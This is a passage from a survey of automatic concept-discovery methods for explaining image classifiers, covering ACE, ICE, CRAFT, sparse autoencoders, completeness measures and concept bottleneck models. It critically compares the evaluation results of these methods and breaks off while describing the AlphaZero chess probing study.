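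A later study, *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025), was less favorable. It showed 41 people new pictures with one region highlighted, and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. With ACE's concepts, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Participants considered only 46% of ACE's concepts recognizable. Telling apart several concepts from one class in new pictures is harder than finding an odd one out, and closer to what someone using an explanation has to do. However, the researchers were testing a competing method, and they used a different network.

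### Whether the network uses them

To check the TCAV rankings, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation pictures, assigned each segment to its most similar concept, and added or removed concepts in order of importance. Adding just the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the network's original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

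These figures depend on how much of the image the five concepts cover. If they cover most of the animal, the network would fail without them regardless of how ACE ranked them. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore compares ACE with other methods by measuring accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed.

Ghorbani and colleagues also placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras and ocean liners, the network classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly. For over half the classes, it classified more than 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. This is stronger evidence than the TCAV scores because it comes from the network's classifications. It shows that the four concepts together are often sufficient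 for a correct classification even when arranged at random, but not that any one of them is necessary.

The best example of discovery was the basketball class, where ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, above the ball. The researchers then inspected 50 training pictures of the class and found a jersey in 48 of them. Someone writing a list of concepts to test might have included balls, hoops and courts but not jerseys. Other results were less surprising. For police vans, the word "Police" was important but the asphalt was not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

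An explanation should also help people predict what a network will do. The researchers behind *CRAFT* tested this by showing people pictures together with the network's answers and an explanation, then asking them to predict its answers for new pictures. They divided the participants' accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a result of 1 means the explanation didn't help:

| Task | ACE | Grad-CAM |
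|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Two kinds of fox | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, an ordinary saliency map, did better than ACE on all three tasks. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it is a serious problem for the claim that automatically found concepts overcome the weaknesses of saliency maps. ACE describes a class as a whole, while Grad-CAM marks the relevant area in each picture, which may be more useful for predicting individual answers.

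### What people still choose

ACE users don't have to choose concepts, but they still have to choose the class pictures, the segmentation algorithm, the number of segments, the layer, the number of clusters and the rules for discarding clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several options for many of these. One clustering algorithm they tried sets the number of clusters itself, but it typically produced 30 to 70, which they then had to merge. They chose k-means with 25 clusters because it gave the best results. Judging which results are best requires some prior idea of what a good concept looks like, so human expectations can still influence what ACE finds.

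These settings can determine whether ACE finds a concept at all. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) applied ACE to a classifier of metal nuts that had a class for nuts with colored marks. With 15 or 200 segments per picture, ACE found the red marks and gave them high scores. With 50 segments, it found no concept that contained them. The runs differed in some other settings, so the number of segments may not be the only cause. But a user who had done only the 50-segment run would have missed the feature that defined the class.

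Users also have to interpret the output. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) ran ACE on GoogLeNet with an earlier layer and 10 clusters per class. They obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 classes, too many for a non-expert to review one by one, so they clustered the concepts again and built software for browsing them. Many of the concepts for "tiger cat" looked like random patches. They took this to mean that GoogLeNet had not learned a sensible idea of the class, and some of the class's training pictures did seem to show tigers. But poor segmentation or clustering could also produce such patches, and ACE's output alone does not show which explanation is right.

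Ghorbani and colleagues described a similar ambiguity. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts, all with high scores. They could not tell whether the network represented the three differently or whether ACE should have merged them into one "ocean" concept.

### What segmentation cannot isolate

ACE can find only concepts that occupy a region of the image. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged that more abstract concepts might be hard to extract this way. The size of an object or the arrangement of its parts, for example, has no segment of its own. Overlapping concepts are also a problem because, as *CRAFT* points out, ACE assigns each segment to a single cluster. A segment showing a red wheel can be an example of "red" or of "wheel", but not both.

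SLIC draws its boundaries without using the network, so a segment may not match anything the network treats as a unit, as Vielhaben and colleagues object. K-means uses the network's activations but ignores what later layers do with them. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes ACE and several later methods for this. Suppose segments differ by up to 10 in one activation and by up to 1 in another, and the class score depends only on the second. With two clusters, k-means will usually split the segments by the first activation. TCAV can rank the two clusters afterward, but it can't regroup the segments.

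Vielhaben and colleagues note that resizing and padding also produce artificial images unlike those the network normally receives, and that they remove information about size. A small hole and a large one can look the same after ACE enlarges them.

The Posada-Moreno team found a related flaw in how ACE computes its scores. The concept examples are resized segments, but the negative examples are complete photographs. The CAV may therefore separate altered pictures from unaltered ones instead of pictures with the concept from pictures without it. A badly chosen set of example pictures causes the same problem in TCAV, but ACE's algorithm creates it for every concept.

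They demonstrated the effect with a network that distinguished cracked from intact concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Cracks were the only meaningful difference between the classes, so a reliable method should have given them a high score. In three ACE runs, no concept scored above 0.61, and most of those that showed cracks scored close to 0. Taken literally, these scores would mean that cracks made the network less likely to predict "cracked". In the run with the smallest segments, the top concepts contained no cracks.

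### Repairing the segments

SPACE, the alternative proposed by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, cuts pictures into equal squares and keeps the 10% that Grad-CAM rates as most important. It fills the network's input with copies of each square, so it never has to enlarge the squares. It prepares the negative examples in the same way, using random squares from other classes. In each of two runs on the concrete pictures, SPACE found a single concept, cracks, with a score of 1.0.

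The researchers also tried both methods on a factory's classifier for metal castings, whose defects were mostly tiny holes. SPACE found the holes, along with a yellow line at an edge and letters on the back of the parts. A domain expert explained that the defective parts came from a different mold, so the network could partly identify defects by recognizing the mold. ACE found the yellow line but no concept specific to the holes, which wrongly suggested that the network relied on the line alone.

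These are good tests because the researchers knew what the defects looked like, but the tests favor SPACE because factory cameras photograph parts from a fixed distance, which makes size more informative than in ordinary photographs. SPACE also changes the segments, the negative examples and the clustering algorithm at once, so the results don't show which change helped most. SPACE's squares must be larger than the features of interest, its tiling creates artificial edges, and it will miss any concept in an area that Grad-CAM rates as unimportant.

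Vielhaben and colleagues' method, MCD, groups the activations at individual positions in a layer's feature maps instead of using segments. When they removed concepts from pictures of ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell faster per pixel removed with MCD than with ACE. Part of this advantage may come from MCD ranking concepts separately for each picture, while ACE uses one ranking per class.

But people found MCD's concepts harder to tell apart than ACE's. In the study by Grobrügge and colleagues, participants matched regions to the correct concept 31% of the time for MCD and 43% for ACE. Many of the concepts MCD found for a class looked alike, and its regions followed the coarse grid of the activation maps instead of the outlines of objects.

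Grobrügge and colleagues therefore brought segmentation back in their method, HU-MCD. It segments images with the Segment Anything Model, a large neural network for outlining objects, and replaces the gray filling with a technique that makes the classifier ignore everything outside the segment. Participants matched 70% of the regions correctly and recognized 67% of the concepts. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports that the concept rankings predicted the network's behavior less well when the researchers went back to gray filling. Keeping segments at their original size, which requires more gray, worked about as well as enlarging them. This suggests that both the gray and the loss of scale do harm.

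The improvement weakened the argument that discovery avoids human bias. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts to the Segment Anything Model's training on outlines annotated by people. HU-MCD's users don't have to label concepts, but the method still depends on earlier human judgments about where one thing ends and another begins. Those outlines also don't separate properties that share a region. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that HU-MCD typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but has trouble with textures, colors and finer distinctions, such as commercial versus military aircraft.

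## Discovery as matrix factorization, from ICE and CRAFT to sparse autoencoders

ACE clusters segments with k-means, describing each segment by the nearest of 25 cluster centers. Later methods replaced k-means with other ways of describing many activations by a few directions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that all of these methods solve the same problem, called dictionary learning. They differ only in the constraints they place on the directions and on how the directions combine to describe an image, and those constraints largely determine which concepts a user sees.

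### One formula, four sets of constraints

Let A be a table with one row of activations for each picture or piece of a picture. The dictionary V contains k directions, which are the candidate concepts. The table U contains coefficients, which give the amount of each direction in each row of A. Every method looks for the U and V whose product comes closest to A:

minimize ‖A − UVᵀ‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The methods add these constraints:

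| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means | Each row uses exactly one direction, with a coefficient of 1 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | U and V contain no negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U from A, and each row uses at most K directions |

Suppose a layer has two activations, one that responds to wheels and one that responds to ladders. A picture of a wheel gives (2, 0), a picture of a ladder gives (0, 2), and a fire engine with both gives (1, 1). The user asks for two concepts.

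K-means has to put the fire engine in a single cluster, although it is equally far from both other pictures. If it joins the wheel, the center of that cluster moves to (1.5, 0.5), which stands for both pictures. The total squared error is 1, and the description of the fire engine no longer includes the ladder.

NMF returns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and describes the fire engine as one part wheel and one part ladder, with zero error.

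PCA, applied without subtracting the average, also has zero error, but it returns the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first means "wheel and ladder together", and all three pictures have the same amount of it. The second means "wheel minus ladder", and no picture could consist of it alone, because activations are never negative after a ReLU.

### ICE and the price of readable concepts

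NMF entered this line of work mainly through *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), which developed ICE as an alternative to ACE. ICE runs whole pictures of one class through the network rather than segments, which avoids ACE's gray padding and resizing. It treats each position in the layer's activation maps as a separate row of A, so a 7-by-7 grid gives 49 rows per picture. Each concept gets a coefficient at every position, and ICE displays these coefficients as a heatmap.

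"Invertible" means that one can multiply U and V back together, pass the result through the rest of the network, and see whether the prediction stays the same. ACE does not allow this check because it discards most segments. The check is easiest at the last convolutional layer, after which many networks only average over positions and apply one set of weights per class. If the weights for "fire engine" are 1 for the wheel activation and 3 for the ladder activation, the fire engine at (1, 1) scores 4, of which the wheel concept contributes 1 and the ladder concept 3. In a real network, the part of the activations that U and V fail to reproduce also contributes to the score.

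Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, k-means and PCA using 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved ResNet-50's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the activations with their NMF or PCA reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points.

They then asked people to match highlighted regions to one of five concepts, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Grobrügge and colleagues later used the same kind of task.

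| Network and pictures | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA preserved predictions best, but people found its concepts hardest to match. NMF's lead over PCA was statistically significant in all three rows, but its lead over k-means was significant only in the second. The percentages are somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who did worse than guessing. Participants also couldn't tell that they were doing badly. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, those who saw PCA's concepts were about half as accurate as those who saw NMF's, but just as confident.

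Fel and colleagues measured the same trade-off without human subjects. They extracted concepts for 10 ImageNet classes from the second-to-last layer of three networks. For ResNet-50 they found:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Coefficients equal to zero | Change between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

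For the last column, Fel and colleagues ran each method on different subsets of the pictures, paired up the resulting directions, and measured how far apart the pairs pointed, so lower is better. In each column, the three methods ranked in the same order for the other two networks. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as the best balance. That is reasonable for someone who wants to describe pictures as combinations of parts, but k-means is better for someone who mainly needs consistent results. Thomas Fel was also first author of *CRAFT*, which uses NMF. The comparison doesn't include sparse autoencoders.

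### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and Sobol indices

*CRAFT* takes random crops of images, averages each crop's activations over all positions, and then applies NMF. It uses the images that the network assigns to the class, including those it misclassifies. In one example, ResNet-50 labeled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and something like ski pants, presumably because photographs of shovels often show people clearing snow.

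The paper criticizes ICE for treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems inconsistent with ICE's design, which uses the same dictionary for every position. Crops do have another advantage, because networks are often trained on crops but rarely on segments surrounded by gray.

CRAFT's first new step addresses the choice of layer. Near the end of a network, activations for all pictures of a class move closer together, so one direction can mix several things a person would separate. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and factorizes those. A concept for "parachute" can then split into several sub-concepts.

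The evidence that splitting concepts into sub-concepts helps is modest. Participants had to find the odd one out among five crops. Using sub-concepts instead of concepts raised accuracy from 61% to 67% among 37 laypeople and from 70% to 75% among 36 machine-learning experts, though the experts' gain was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of each group also thought a crop fit better with its sub-concept than with the broader concept. But a smaller, more uniform group will usually look like a better fit for its own members, so this preference is weak evidence that the split matters to the network.

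The next step replaces the TCAV score with a measure called the total Sobol index. CRAFT multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score Y. It repeats this many times. The index for concept i is the share of the variation in Y that would remain, on average, if all the other multipliers were held fixed:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th)] / Var(Y)

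For the fire engine, Y = m₁ + 3m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers for wheel and ladder. Each multiplier has a variance of 1/12, so the wheel contributes 1/12 to the variance of Y and the ladder contributes 9/12. Dividing each by the total of 10/12 gives Sobol indices of 0.1 and 0.9. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1.0, because more of either raises the class score. Unlike TCAV, the Sobol index measures the size of an effect, but it doesn't show the direction. If wheels lowered the score by 1, their index would still be 0.1.

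CRAFT removed concepts in order of importance on more than 100,000 images, and the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. The same was true when PCA and other factorizations replaced NMF, so the gain doesn't depend on how one finds the concepts.

CRAFT also traces each coefficient back to the pixels and draws a separate heatmap for every concept. These heatmaps seem to help users. In the test where ACE had helped people predict a network's answers less than Grad-CAM did, *CRAFT* scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves, against 1.34 for Grad-CAM and 1.38 for CRAFT without the heatmaps. On leaves it scored 1.15, barely above the 1.13 of two ordinary saliency methods. On the two kinds of fox it scored 0.87, which means people predicted the network's answers less well with the explanation than without it.

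### How much of the network the concepts recover

A list of important concepts can still leave out most of what a network does. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case, in which a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time. Knowing whether one of the concepts is present then predicts the answer no better than a coin flip. TCAV may miss both concepts, because adding either one raises the network's "yes" output in some pictures and lowers it in others.

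They proposed measuring the completeness of the whole set. First they compute how strongly each concept appears in each part of a picture. They then train a small network to turn these concept scores back into activations, pass the result through the remaining layers of the original network, and count correct answers:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

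If a network is right 90% of the time, guessing gives 10%, and the concepts alone give 70%, completeness is 60/80, or 0.75.

ConceptSHAP divides this number among the concepts. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a concept adds over every order in which one could add the concepts. With m concepts and η for completeness, the importance of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S with i) − η(S)]

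where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts and |S| is the size of that set. Suppose the wheel alone gives a completeness of 0.5, the ladder alone 0.6, and both together 0.9. The wheel adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.4. The ladder's share is 0.5, and the two add up to 0.9. In the "exactly one" example, each concept gets 0.5, although neither is worth anything alone.

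Yeh and colleagues also searched for directions that maximize completeness, with an added reward for directions that lie close to real patches and far from each other. They tested this on generated pictures containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. People who looked at the patches nearest to each of the five directions recognized all five relevant shapes. The average was 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means, and 3.0 with a version of ACE. This makes sense, because a method that only reproduces activations doesn't favor the shapes that determine the labels. The test was small, with eight people per method, and the shapes were much easier to separate than the contents of a photograph.

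Completeness shares a weakness with linear probes. A high value shows that a newly trained network can predict the correct label from the concept scores, but it doesn't show that the original network uses those concepts. Completeness also measures accuracy against the correct labels, so reproducing the original network's errors would not raise it.

MCD, from Vielhaben and colleagues, allows a concept to be a plane or a larger subspace, which suits concepts that vary in more than one way. It groups activations by sparse subspace clustering, which looks for points that can be written as combinations of a few others in the same group, and then uses PCA to find the main directions within each group. Everything that no concept covers goes into one leftover subspace. This makes MCD complete by construction, because at the last layer the contributions of the concepts and the leftover add up exactly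 to the class score, apart from the network's bias term.

If MCD had found only the ladder direction in the invented layer, the fire engine's score of 4 would split into 3 for the ladder and 1 for the leftover. The parts would add up exactly even if the directions were chosen at random, so the useful measure is how much of the score is left over. Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs significantly fewer concepts to cover a given share of the score than methods whose concepts are single directions. This comparison slightly favors MCD, since each of its concepts may contain several directions.

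### Why good reconstruction does not show use

In the example with wheels and ladders, NMF and PCA both reproduced the activations perfectly. Both dictionaries are therefore also perfectly complete, because whatever the network computes from the activations, it could compute from either set of coefficients. Yet one dictionary contains a ladder and the other contains "wheel minus ladder". The same thing happens in any layer. For every invertible table of numbers R,

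UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ)

so one can mix the directions in endless ways without changing the reconstruction at all. Constraints such as non-negativity rule out most of the mixtures, but researchers impose them because they expect concepts to behave that way, and the network may not.

A direction can also help reconstruct activations without affecting the network's prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St. Bernard on a lawn. Grass may be a large part of what the layer represents, so a good dictionary will include it, even if the network would recognize the dog equally well on a carpet. Every method therefore scores the importance of concepts in a separate step after extraction. Fel and colleagues showed that almost any saliency method can be used for this step if it is applied to the coefficients instead of the pixels. They proved that at the second-to-last layer, where the class score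 is a weighted sum, four such methods rank concepts optimally for tests that add or remove concepts one by one. The plain gradient that TCAV uses isn't one of the four, because it doesn't account for how much of a concept an image contains.

Scoring each picture separately can also show why a network makes mistakes. For lemons, peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures, and the network labeled an orange "lemon" because of its peel. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

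The opposite error is also possible because NMF, like ACE's k-means, ignores what later layers do with the activations. A dictionary can reproduce most of the activations and still lose the small part that decides the class score. Bhusal and colleagues found such cases when they took images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, and ran the rest of the network. For the class "train", the network still classified only 40% of the images correctly.

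Their method, FACE, adds a penalty to NMF:

minimize ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(predictions from A ‖ predictions from UVᵀ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. For two networks on ImageNet, the results were:

| Method | ResNet-34: reconstruction error | ResNet-34: KL | MobileNetV2: reconstruction error | MobileNetV2: KL |
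|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.117 | 0.469 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.191 | 0.400 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.221 |

ICE had the smallest reconstruction error on both networks and changed the predictions the most. FACE's advantage over CRAFT is small on ResNet-34 and large on MobileNetV2. Bhusal and colleagues also use the KL value to bound how much the probabilities can differ, but the bound is loose. A KL of 0.22 allows a total difference of up to 0.66, out of a possible 2.

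The choice of method can change what a user concludes about the model. For photographs of people with gray hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, ICE's was the forehead, and FACE's was the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. FACE's concepts do better in tests that remove or restore concepts, which supports this reading, but they didn't change the hair in the photographs to see how the network's output would change. They also didn't test whether people can recognize FACE's concepts.

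Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, worked out how reconstruction, predictions and completeness are related. They proved that

completeness error ≤ prediction error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The prediction error is how much the network's outputs change when reconstructed activations replace the real ones. The completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concept coefficients can achieve. The first inequality holds because decoding the coefficients and running the rest of the network is one such function. L is the largest factor by which the remaining layers can magnify a change in the activations, and the second inequality follows from that definition.

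Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees perfect completeness. When reconstruction is imperfect, the loss of completeness depends on L, which is why a small reconstruction error can still ruin the predictions for trains. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, the prediction error was only about a quarter of the upper limit at the last layer and a tenth of it slightly earlier. Most of what the dictionaries lost lay in directions that hardly affected the output, so the failures that FACE reports are probably not typical of this network. Training new functions to read the coefficients reduced the error by at most about 9%, so better decoding could not recover most of the missing information, which the coefficients no longer contained.

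Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover what the concepts mean. The guarantees cannot cover meaning because they apply equally to the ladder and to "wheel minus ladder".

### Sparse autoencoders and the problem of repeated runs

ICE and CRAFT build a small dictionary for one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of directions for all pictures at once. It has two parts. An encoder multiplies the activations a by learned weights W, adds constants b, and applies a function σ that leaves most coefficients at zero. A decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds them up:

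z = σ(Wa + b)  and  â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_kd_k

Training adjusts the weights, the constants and the directions to bring â close to a. In the TopK version, σ keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. Other versions penalize large coefficients or learn a threshold for each one. Because training works on small batches of data, it can use far more images than the usual NMF algorithms can.

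The dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has activations, which makes new descriptions possible. Suppose the dictionary for the invented layer has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), with the same numbers as encoder weights and K = 1. The fire engine's coefficients are 1, 1 and 1.41. Only the largest is kept, and 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) gives back (1, 1). The wheel and the ladder each use their own direction, so the reconstruction is exact for all three pictures. The fire engine is now a single concept instead of a wheel plus a ladder, which changes the apparent importance of the parts. Removing the ladder from the NMF description lowers the score from 4 to 1, but the new description of the fire engine has no separate ladder to remove.

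Since many dictionaries can fit the same activations, two training runs may end up with different ones. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this on large vision models, including DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They then paired the directions from different runs as favorably as possible and averaged the cosine similarities, so 1 means identical dictionaries. With 2,000 directions on DINOv2, they found:

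| Method | Variation in activations explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Sparse autoencoder with learned thresholds | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants that accept negative activations, which transformers produce. They were stable but explained much less of the activations.

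As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret an agreement of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts return in a second run and half are new. The average would be the same if every direction had turned by about 57 degrees, but then no concept would return. In their rabbit example, the second most important concept in one run had no close match in the other (the best cosine similarity was 0.58), which a user who ran the method only once could not detect.

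Their remedy is based on archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. In the invented layer, this allows any direction between (2, 0) and (0, 2) but excludes "wheel minus ladder". To keep the computation manageable, they average 32,000 cluster centers instead of all the activations. The relaxed version in the table also lets each direction move a short distance from its average, which restores almost all of the lost accuracy.

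The improvement in stability is large, but part of it may come from how the directions are initialized. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster center, so runs that use the same centers would start from the same dictionary, while ordinary sparse autoencoders start from random directions. Stability is also only a minimum requirement, because a method can make the same mistake in every run.

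Fel and colleagues therefore ran two tests with a known target. In the first, they checked whether the dictionary contained directions close to the final layer's weights for each class. With 32,000 directions on a vision transformer, the average similarity of the best match was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal version. But on another network, ConvNeXt, the relaxed archetypal version did worse than TopK when the dictionary had only 512 directions. The test concerns whole classes, so it doesn't show whether the dictionary has the right directions for wheels or ladders.

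In the second test, they made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20 and gave each method as many directions as there were objects. They then checked whether some direction indicated the presence of each object. Both archetypal versions were right about 94% to 96% of the time, and TopK 81% to 83%. Answering "absent" every time would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the ordinary sparse autoencoders separated the objects rather poorly.

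Among 16,000 directions from DINOv2, Fel and colleagues point out one that responds to the shadows of dogs, one that responds to barbers but not their customers, and one that responds to the edges of petals. Few people would have listed these as concepts to test, and it would have been hard to separate a barber from a customer with ACE's segments. The three examples are hand-picked, and their names are guesses based on the images that activate them most. Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 may use the shadows to estimate depth, but they did not test whether removing that direction makes its depth estimates worse.

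## The case for combining labels with discovery

Several research groups use labels and discovery as steps in one procedure, taking names from the labels and using discovery to find candidate concepts that nobody listed. The result depends a good deal on which step comes first.

### Discovering concepts and then naming them

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* that engineers need both approaches to compare what a network has learned with what people already know. They worked with object detectors, networks that draw boxes around people and other objects. Because labeled pictures of body parts are expensive, they used ICE, the matrix factorization method, to find candidate examples.

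They ran ICE on about 2,700 boxes showing people, at three layers of the detector YOLOv5, and looked through the 30 concepts it returned. They kept three, which they named "legs", "head" and "torso", and saved 100 image patches for each. They pasted the patches onto random noise and trained a CAV to tell each concept from the others, as in TCAV.

To measure stability, they trained each CAV 15 times from different starting conditions and multiplied the CAVs' F1 score by the average cosine similarity between CAVs from different runs. The F1 score measures how well the CAVs recognized the concept in new pictures, with 1 as the maximum. In one YOLOv5 layer, ordinary CAVs had an F1 score of 0.94 but a similarity of only 0.66, for a stability of 0.62. Averaging each channel over all positions before training raised stability considerably, from 0.20 to 0.73 in the earliest layer they tested.

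ICE had taken the patches from YOLOv5, but CAVs trained on the same patches also worked in two other detectors, with F1 scores of up to 0.95 and 0.96. The patches were therefore useful beyond the network they came from. The test was easy, though, because each CAV only had to tell three body parts apart against a background of noise.

When an algorithm finds concepts first and people name them afterwards, naming is the weak point. If people keep only the concepts they can name, they save labeling work but lose whatever else the algorithm found. For a person detector, they might keep legs, heads and torsos, which anyone listing concepts by hand would have thought of.

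### Starting with labels and explaining the remainder

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first uses labels to reproduce as many of a network's answers as it can, then looks for a few directions that account for the rest.

The first stage fits a linear model that predicts the network's answer from A(x), a list of ones and zeros showing whether picture x contains a bed, sky and so on. A penalty keeps most of the weights W at zero. The second stage freezes those weights and adds a term based on the network's activations f(x):

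class scores = W A(x) + V U f(x)

U reduces the activations to r numbers, and V turns those numbers into class scores. If both terms were fitted at once, the second could reproduce the network's final layer and leave nothing for the labels to explain. Keeping r small limits how much is left to interpret.

Ramaswamy and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using pictures with labels for 112 objects and parts. The table shows the share of the network's predictions that each explanation reproduced. The upper limit comes from a linear model that uses all the activations.

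| Task | Labels alone | Labels and 8 directions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | not needed | 97.7% |
| 16 kinds of scene | 46.2% | over 75% | 78.0% |

Six labels (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough for the indoor–outdoor task. In the 16-way task, 29 labels reproduced 99% of the network's "home or hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven other categories. The pictures were unevenly spread across the categories, which may explain part of this gap.

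The pictures at the extremes of the leftover directions showed, for example, castle-like buildings and people eating. Someone could label these, add them to the list and run the method again. The main attraction of starting with labels is that people only have to interpret what the labels missed.

However, starting with labels also favors them over unlabeled concepts. Suppose a network recognizes hotel rooms by their curtains, nobody has labeled curtains, and almost every room with a bed has them. The label "bed" will then predict the network's output, leaving little for the second stage to find. Because the first stage doesn't use the activations, a good fit shows only that the labels predict the output, and the network may still be using something else. A poor fit is more informative because it shows that a weighted sum of the listed labels is not enough to predict the output.

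Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that someone could cite a small number of leftover directions as evidence that a model is interpretable. In the 16-way task, eight unnamed directions accounted for about 29 percentage points of the network's answers.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is designed to have no remainder. Its makers train it to predict a list of labeled concepts and then to predict the class from those concepts alone:

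c = σ(W₁a + b₁)  and  y = softmax(W₂c + b₂)

Here a is the list of activations, σ maps each concept value into the range from 0 to 1, and y contains the class probabilities. A user can read the values in c and correct them. If the model wrongly gives "yellow beak" a value of 0.9, the user can set it to 0 and see whether the prediction changes.

Information can leak through the bottleneck. When developers train both steps together, a value of 0.74 instead of 0.71 for "yellow beak" can help identify a species for reasons unrelated to beaks. Ramaswamy and colleagues found signs of this in a published model that used 112 attributes to recognize 200 kinds of birds. An explanation using the true attribute labels reproduced only 29.4% of the model's answers, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same birds. Adding eight more directions to the explanation raised the bottleneck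 model's figure to over 80%. The researchers had only about 17 pictures per species for fitting the explanation, so both low figures may partly reflect a lack of data.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) note that rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 and training the two steps separately greatly reduces leakage but lowers accuracy. They replace the concept list with text. A multimodal model describes each picture, a program removes class names from the descriptions, and a text classifier predicts the class from the edited text alone. Erasing phrases one at a time shows which ones affected the prediction. This design prevents visual information from bypassing the text, but it explains only the new text classifier, so auditing an existing image classifier would still require another method.

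### Probing and factorizing a chess network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) shows what researchers can learn by using labels and discovery on the same network, although it studies chess rather than vision. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and the researchers tested whether it had learned human chess concepts anyway. They included Been Kim, who had worked on both TCAV and ACE, and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik.

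Labels are easy to produce in chess because a program can compute them from the position. The researchers took concepts such as king safety from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and programmed 116 more, such as whether a player has both bishops. They then trained linear probes on the activations of each of the network's 20 blocks, using up to 100,000 positions per concept. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board instead of the activations, and probes that predicted random numbers instead of a concept.

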